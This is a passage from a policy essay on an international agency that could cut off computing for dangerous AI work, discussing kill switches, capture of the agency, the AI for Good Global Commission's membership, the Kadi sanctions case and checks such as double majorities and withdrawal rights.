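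American audit laws would help only indirectly. Illinois's threshold for a catastrophe is a billion dollars in damage, which is more than a tenth of what Barbados produces in a year, so an attack could do serious damage there and still fall below the threshold.

A right to switch off purchased systems would be easier to write into a contract. The government could disconnect a malfunctioning model from its hospitals or tax office without paying a penalty or waiting for the supplier's consent. It would need a second system or staff who could take over the work, because otherwise officials might not dare to use the right. The contract should also specify who may switch a system off.

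But a switch on the systems that Barbados buys wouldn't stop an agent that attacks from a data centre in Virginia. Only the laboratory, its cloud company or the American authorities could shut that agent down. In California, Newsom has ordered state officials to report by 16 November on whether a government-verified kill switch for frontier models would be feasible, according to Mondaq. Californian or federal officials would probably control any such switch, so Barbados would need them to agree to use it at its request, as well as a contract with the laboratory. It might get better terms on both by negotiating together with its Caribbean neighbours, since a laboratory can more easily do without one island's business than a whole region's.

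## Holding the global institution to account

The bank in Barbados could at least try to sue an American laboratory. It would have less chance against an international agency, because governments usually give international organisations immunity from national courts. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but American courts dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity. An agency with the power to cut off a country's chips could also do great harm, so its founders would need to decide beforehand who can overrule it and who can bring complaints against it.

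### How an agency could go wrong

Powerful governments could capture the agency through its rules. The five permanent members of the Security Council have held their vetoes since 1945, and any of them can block an amendment that would take the vetoes away. India, now the world's most populous country, has no veto. Custom can have the same effect. By tradition, an American runs the World Bank and a European runs the International Monetary Fund.

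Scher and colleagues propose a treaty against superintelligence that the United States and China would run at first. They expect to add other states with significant power or leverage over AI to this group. They want few governments to control changes to the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. That makes sense for a treaty that depends on two rivals, but the two could agree to overlook each other's military projects while enforcing the limits on everyone else.

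Companies could capture the agency too. It would need engineers who understand frontier training, but most of them work for the developers it would regulate, and some of those it hired would hope to go back. A large developer might also lobby for expensive safety rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford, and the agency might wrongly believe the developer was acting in the public interest.

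Even an honest agency can expand beyond its mandate. The Security Council had a reason each time it widened its sanctions on the Taliban in Afghanistan. It imposed them in 1999, extended them to Osama bin Laden and his associates a year later, and dropped the link to Afghanistan in 2002, so the list could include people anywhere. An agency that could cut off compute to prevent catastrophes would probably get requests to use the same power against copyright infringement, then disinformation, then anything a member government called extremism.

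Permanent lock-in would be worse than these other failures, which leave some chance of correction. If the governments that run the agency used advanced AI for surveillance while denying it to rival states and domestic opponents, neither group would have the means to replace them. The same people or their chosen successors could then stay in charge indefinitely.

### Who sits on the AI for Good Global Commission

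The AI for Good Global Commission has no power over compute, but its membership shows whom a UN agency invited to join a new AI body it set up. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General Launch AI for Good* lists its 44 founding members. Of these, 27 are company executives or investors, and another heads the mobile networks' trade association. Eight represent national governments, and six come from the African Union, UN agencies and other intergovernmental bodies.

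No member of the Commission was chosen as an academic. Two work for non-profit organisations. Jesper Brodin chairs The B Team, a group of business leaders, and Father Eric Salobir runs the Human Technology Foundation. The common complaint that the Commission has no civil society members is therefore slightly overstated, but no member leads a human rights or consumer group.

In July, more than 45 organisations and experts, including ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, objected in the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They asked the ITU, the UN agency that set up the Commission, to let civil society and academics participate in it independently, and to explain how the Commission's work would differ from that of the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Their broader complaint is that such bodies often consult outsiders only after setting the priorities.

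Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with marginalised people are the quickest to hear from the people AI affects. This matters for the AI for Good Global Commission, whose *Strategic Overview* says it will study how the concentration of compute affects AI's development. The heads of Nvidia and Amazon and the president of Microsoft would then help assess their own companies' dominance.

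The AI for Good Global Commission has answered only indirectly. On 30 June its *About Us* page listed civil society among the groups it brings together. By 19 August the Commission had removed those words and promised that new commissioners would join. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, who co-chairs the Commission, said in July that its success depended on cooperation between the public and private sectors, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). In October he told the members that AI's benefits would grow "if we all have a voice", according to KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026). The KT Press article mentions no new members from civil society.

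The Commission does better on geographic representation. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, points out that Africa has more policymakers on it than any other region, including ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. She sees this as a chance to press for the continent's priorities, but warns that spreading AI through the same few companies may reproduce the concentration it is supposed to reduce.

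A body that wants to widen access to AI has reason to include companies, because they can supply it. Campaign groups aren't elected either, and nobody can easily check whom they represent. Still, the UN's Scientific Panel combines members from academia, business, civil society and government, as the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows. The Commission's imbalance does limited harm while the Commission can only make recommendations. But the same membership on a body that allocated compute would let the sellers of chips and cloud services help decide who could have them.

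### The case against a world authority

Even if a global compute agency had the right members, some critics would still object to it, first on grounds of sovereignty. Voters can remove a government that makes bad rules about AI, but not an international official who does. Their own government could truthfully say that it had opposed the agency's rule and lost, and many of the other votes would come from governments that nobody elected.

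If a world government became oppressive, people would also have no freer country to flee to or copy. East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and many fled. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past dictatorships. Immanuel Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

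The same problem would arise if an agency made an honest mistake. For example, if it banned a harmless line of research that could have produced new medicines, no country could prove it wrong by allowing the work.

A defender could reply that an agency isn't a world government if it has no army, collects no taxes, and has power over only one kind of machine. That is a good answer for an agency that keeps records and sends inspectors, but a weaker one for an agency that can switch chips off, because it could make a small country obey without soldiers.

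Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". But they expect that without it, control over an obedient superintelligence would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", probably at a private company. Nobody would have given those people a mandate to rule. The treaty would at least involve governments and give them time to work out how to govern such a system.

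This is the best argument for a global body, but it depends on the alternative being as bad as feared. If superintelligence is far off, or if several companies and countries reach it at about the same time, power might stay more widely spread without a treaty. Several countries could also regulate their own developers without a common authority. Scher and colleagues would answer that the least cautious country would then determine everyone's risk.

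Their reply also supports some global bodies more than others. An agency that only restricts training can abuse its power mainly by refusing permission or by spying on the people it inspects. A consortium with a monopoly on frontier AI, such as the proposed MAGIC, would have those powers and also own the most capable model. Whoever captured it could become the small group the argument is supposed to guard against.

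Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They would also keep the treaty in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving safety problems and strong protection against misuse. Leaders might also require progress on mass unemployment and the concentration of power. These are sensible aims, but governments could argue for decades about whether they had met them, and rulers who benefited from the restrictions would have a reason to keep claiming that the conditions were unmet.

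### Yassin Kadi's eleven years on a list

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his money, and the European Union did so through its own regulation. Nobody gave him a hearing or showed him the evidence, and no UN court could consider an appeal.

Kadi challenged the EU regulation. A lower court rejected his case in 2005 because it thought EU judges had almost no power to review what the Security Council required. The European Court of Justice's press release *Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008) explains that the higher court disagreed because it could review the EU's regulation without ruling on the UN resolution behind it.

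The judges accepted that a freeze has to come as a surprise, since an owner with advance warning could move the money. But they held that the EU should have given Kadi the reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and a chance to answer them. They annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. They noted that the freeze might still prove justified.

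The EU sent Kadi a summary of its reasons and froze his money again. He won again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2013 because the EU had not substantiated the allegations against him.

Cases like Kadi's put pressure on the UN. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless all the sanctions committee's members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi's name in October 2012. The ombudsperson still isn't a judge, depends on governments to share secret evidence, and covers only one of the UN's sanctions lists.

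#### A company that loses its chips

Suppose an intelligence service tells an international agency that a biotechnology company in Nairobi is training a dangerous model on virus data. The agency orders its member states to make cloud providers cut the company off. Kadi's case suggests how the agency could do this fairly.

The institution could cut off a company's access to computing without warning, because the company might otherwise copy its model's weights to another country. It would give the company reasons within a week and a hearing within a month, before an independent reviewer allowed to read the secret evidence. In the meantime, the company would keep enough computing to pay its staff and retrieve its files, much as EU sanctions rules let national authorities release frozen money for rent and medical bills. If the reviewer sided with the company, it would regain access unless the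 member states voted overwhelmingly against this.

Delay would hurt the company more than it hurts someone with a frozen bank account. Kadi's money still existed when the freeze ended, but nobody can give back unused chip time. If the company had reserved 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, a 90-day suspension would waste $8.6 million. It could easily go bankrupt before winning its case, so the agency would need short deadlines and money to compensate those it wrongly cut off. A university researcher who lost access might lose less money but still miss a grant or doctorate deadline.

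Kadi won in court because the EU had to pass its own regulation to freeze his money. A national court could similarly review a Kenyan order to a cloud company. But if the agency could stop the chips itself by refusing to renew their digital licences, a court might have no Kenyan order to annul. Faster technical enforcement would therefore remove a legal protection unless the treaty also created a tribunal that could order the agency to restore access.

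Allowing national courts to intervene also has risks. A court might protect a company that really is dangerous, or a government might use obedient judges to get out of its obligations. The three-month delay in Kadi's case is a useful compromise because it let the court reject an unfair procedure without immediately releasing the money.

### Complaints from people the agency never met

An agency's decisions can harm people they don't target. Residents near a regional compute pool might lose their water supply to its cooling system, or patients might lose a diagnostic service because the agency suspended the service's supplier.

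The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a large dam in India, to hear complaints of this kind. Two or more people can complain that a project has harmed them, or probably will, because the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel decides whether the complaint qualifies and, if the Bank's board approves, investigates. The Bank's managers then propose how to respond to the findings, and the board decides.

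The Panel's three members serve a single five-year term and can't work for the Bank afterwards, so they have less reason to please its managers. In its first case, villagers and campaigners complained about a planned hydroelectric dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. But the Panel can't order the Bank to stop a project or compensate anyone. It mainly checks whether the Bank followed its own rules, so it can miss harm that those rules allow.

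A compute agency could copy the procedure and strengthen it by letting the panel start an investigation without permission from the member governments, because a government may be involved in the abuse. For example, a student might suspect that her own ministry asked the agency to block her account. She would also need to be able to complain confidentially and in her own language.

### What the checks cost

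The agency's founders could combine these procedures with other checks, but all of them make it slower or weaker in some way.

| Check | What it should prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Double majority | One group of states deciding for all | Slower votes and more deadlock |
| Published reasons | Arbitrary or biased refusals | Evaders may learn how the agency detects them |
| Independent review | Mistakes and punishment without evidence | Dangerous work may resume if the reviewer is wrong |
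| Individual complaints | Harm that governments ignore | Staff time, including time spent on weak complaints |
| Term limits | Officials who entrench themselves | Loss of experience |
| Expiry dates | Powers that outlast their purpose | Members may stockpile chips and wait |
| Right to leave | Members trapped in an abusive system | Dangerous work can move to a country that leaves |

A double majority requires a decision to pass two different counts. Many EU laws, for example, need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The choice of the second count affects who could block a compute agency's decisions. If the agency used the same population rule worldwide, China and India together would come close to a veto, since they have about 35 percent of the world's people. If it counted computing power instead, the United States could block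 any decision alone.

Any vote of this kind could also take too long. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could pass 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, while governments might spend three months negotiating. The agency could let a few duty officers halt a training run for two weeks and require a double majority to extend the halt. The officers could act quickly but couldn't keep anyone offline for long on their own. But if the members failed to agree on an extension, a dangerous run would restart.

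The agency could publish a short summary of its reasons immediately and the details once they could no longer help anyone evade detection. Member governments might still share less intelligence if they expected their tips to appear in a public document. Term limits are probably the check with the fewest drawbacks, but they achieve little if the same governments choose every successor.

Expiry dates give weaker members a chance to renegotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons gave up a chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. An AI treaty could instead let its most intrusive powers, such as tracking researchers, expire every five years unless a double majority renewed them. The limits on the largest training runs could last longer, so that nobody could stockpile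 chips and wait just a few years for the limits to expire.

The right to leave is the hardest check to design. It protects a country from an agency that others have captured, but a government that wants to train a dangerous model has the most reason to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, which gave other governments more than three years to respond. A country that already had 50,000 chips could finish a very large training run within two months of leaving. Developers elsewhere might also move there, and other members would be less willing to keep limiting their own developers.

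Easy exit also protects powerful countries more than weak ones. If the United States threatened to leave an agency that depended on American chips, the other members would probably make concessions, because its departure could end the agency. Barbados could leave too, but it would lose its access to a regional pool, and its departure would have little effect on the agency.

Founders could require two years' notice before a country withdraws and keep inspectors in its data centres during that time, though a determined government could still expel the inspectors. Founders could also let a country give up its vote and benefits immediately but remain bound for longer by the limits on dangerous training. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, offers a precedent. Italy left it in 2016, but investments already made there kept their protection for another 20 years.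 Governments accepted that rule for power plants and oil fields, but they would find it harder to accept for a technology that might decide a war, especially if they thought a rival had taken control of the agency.
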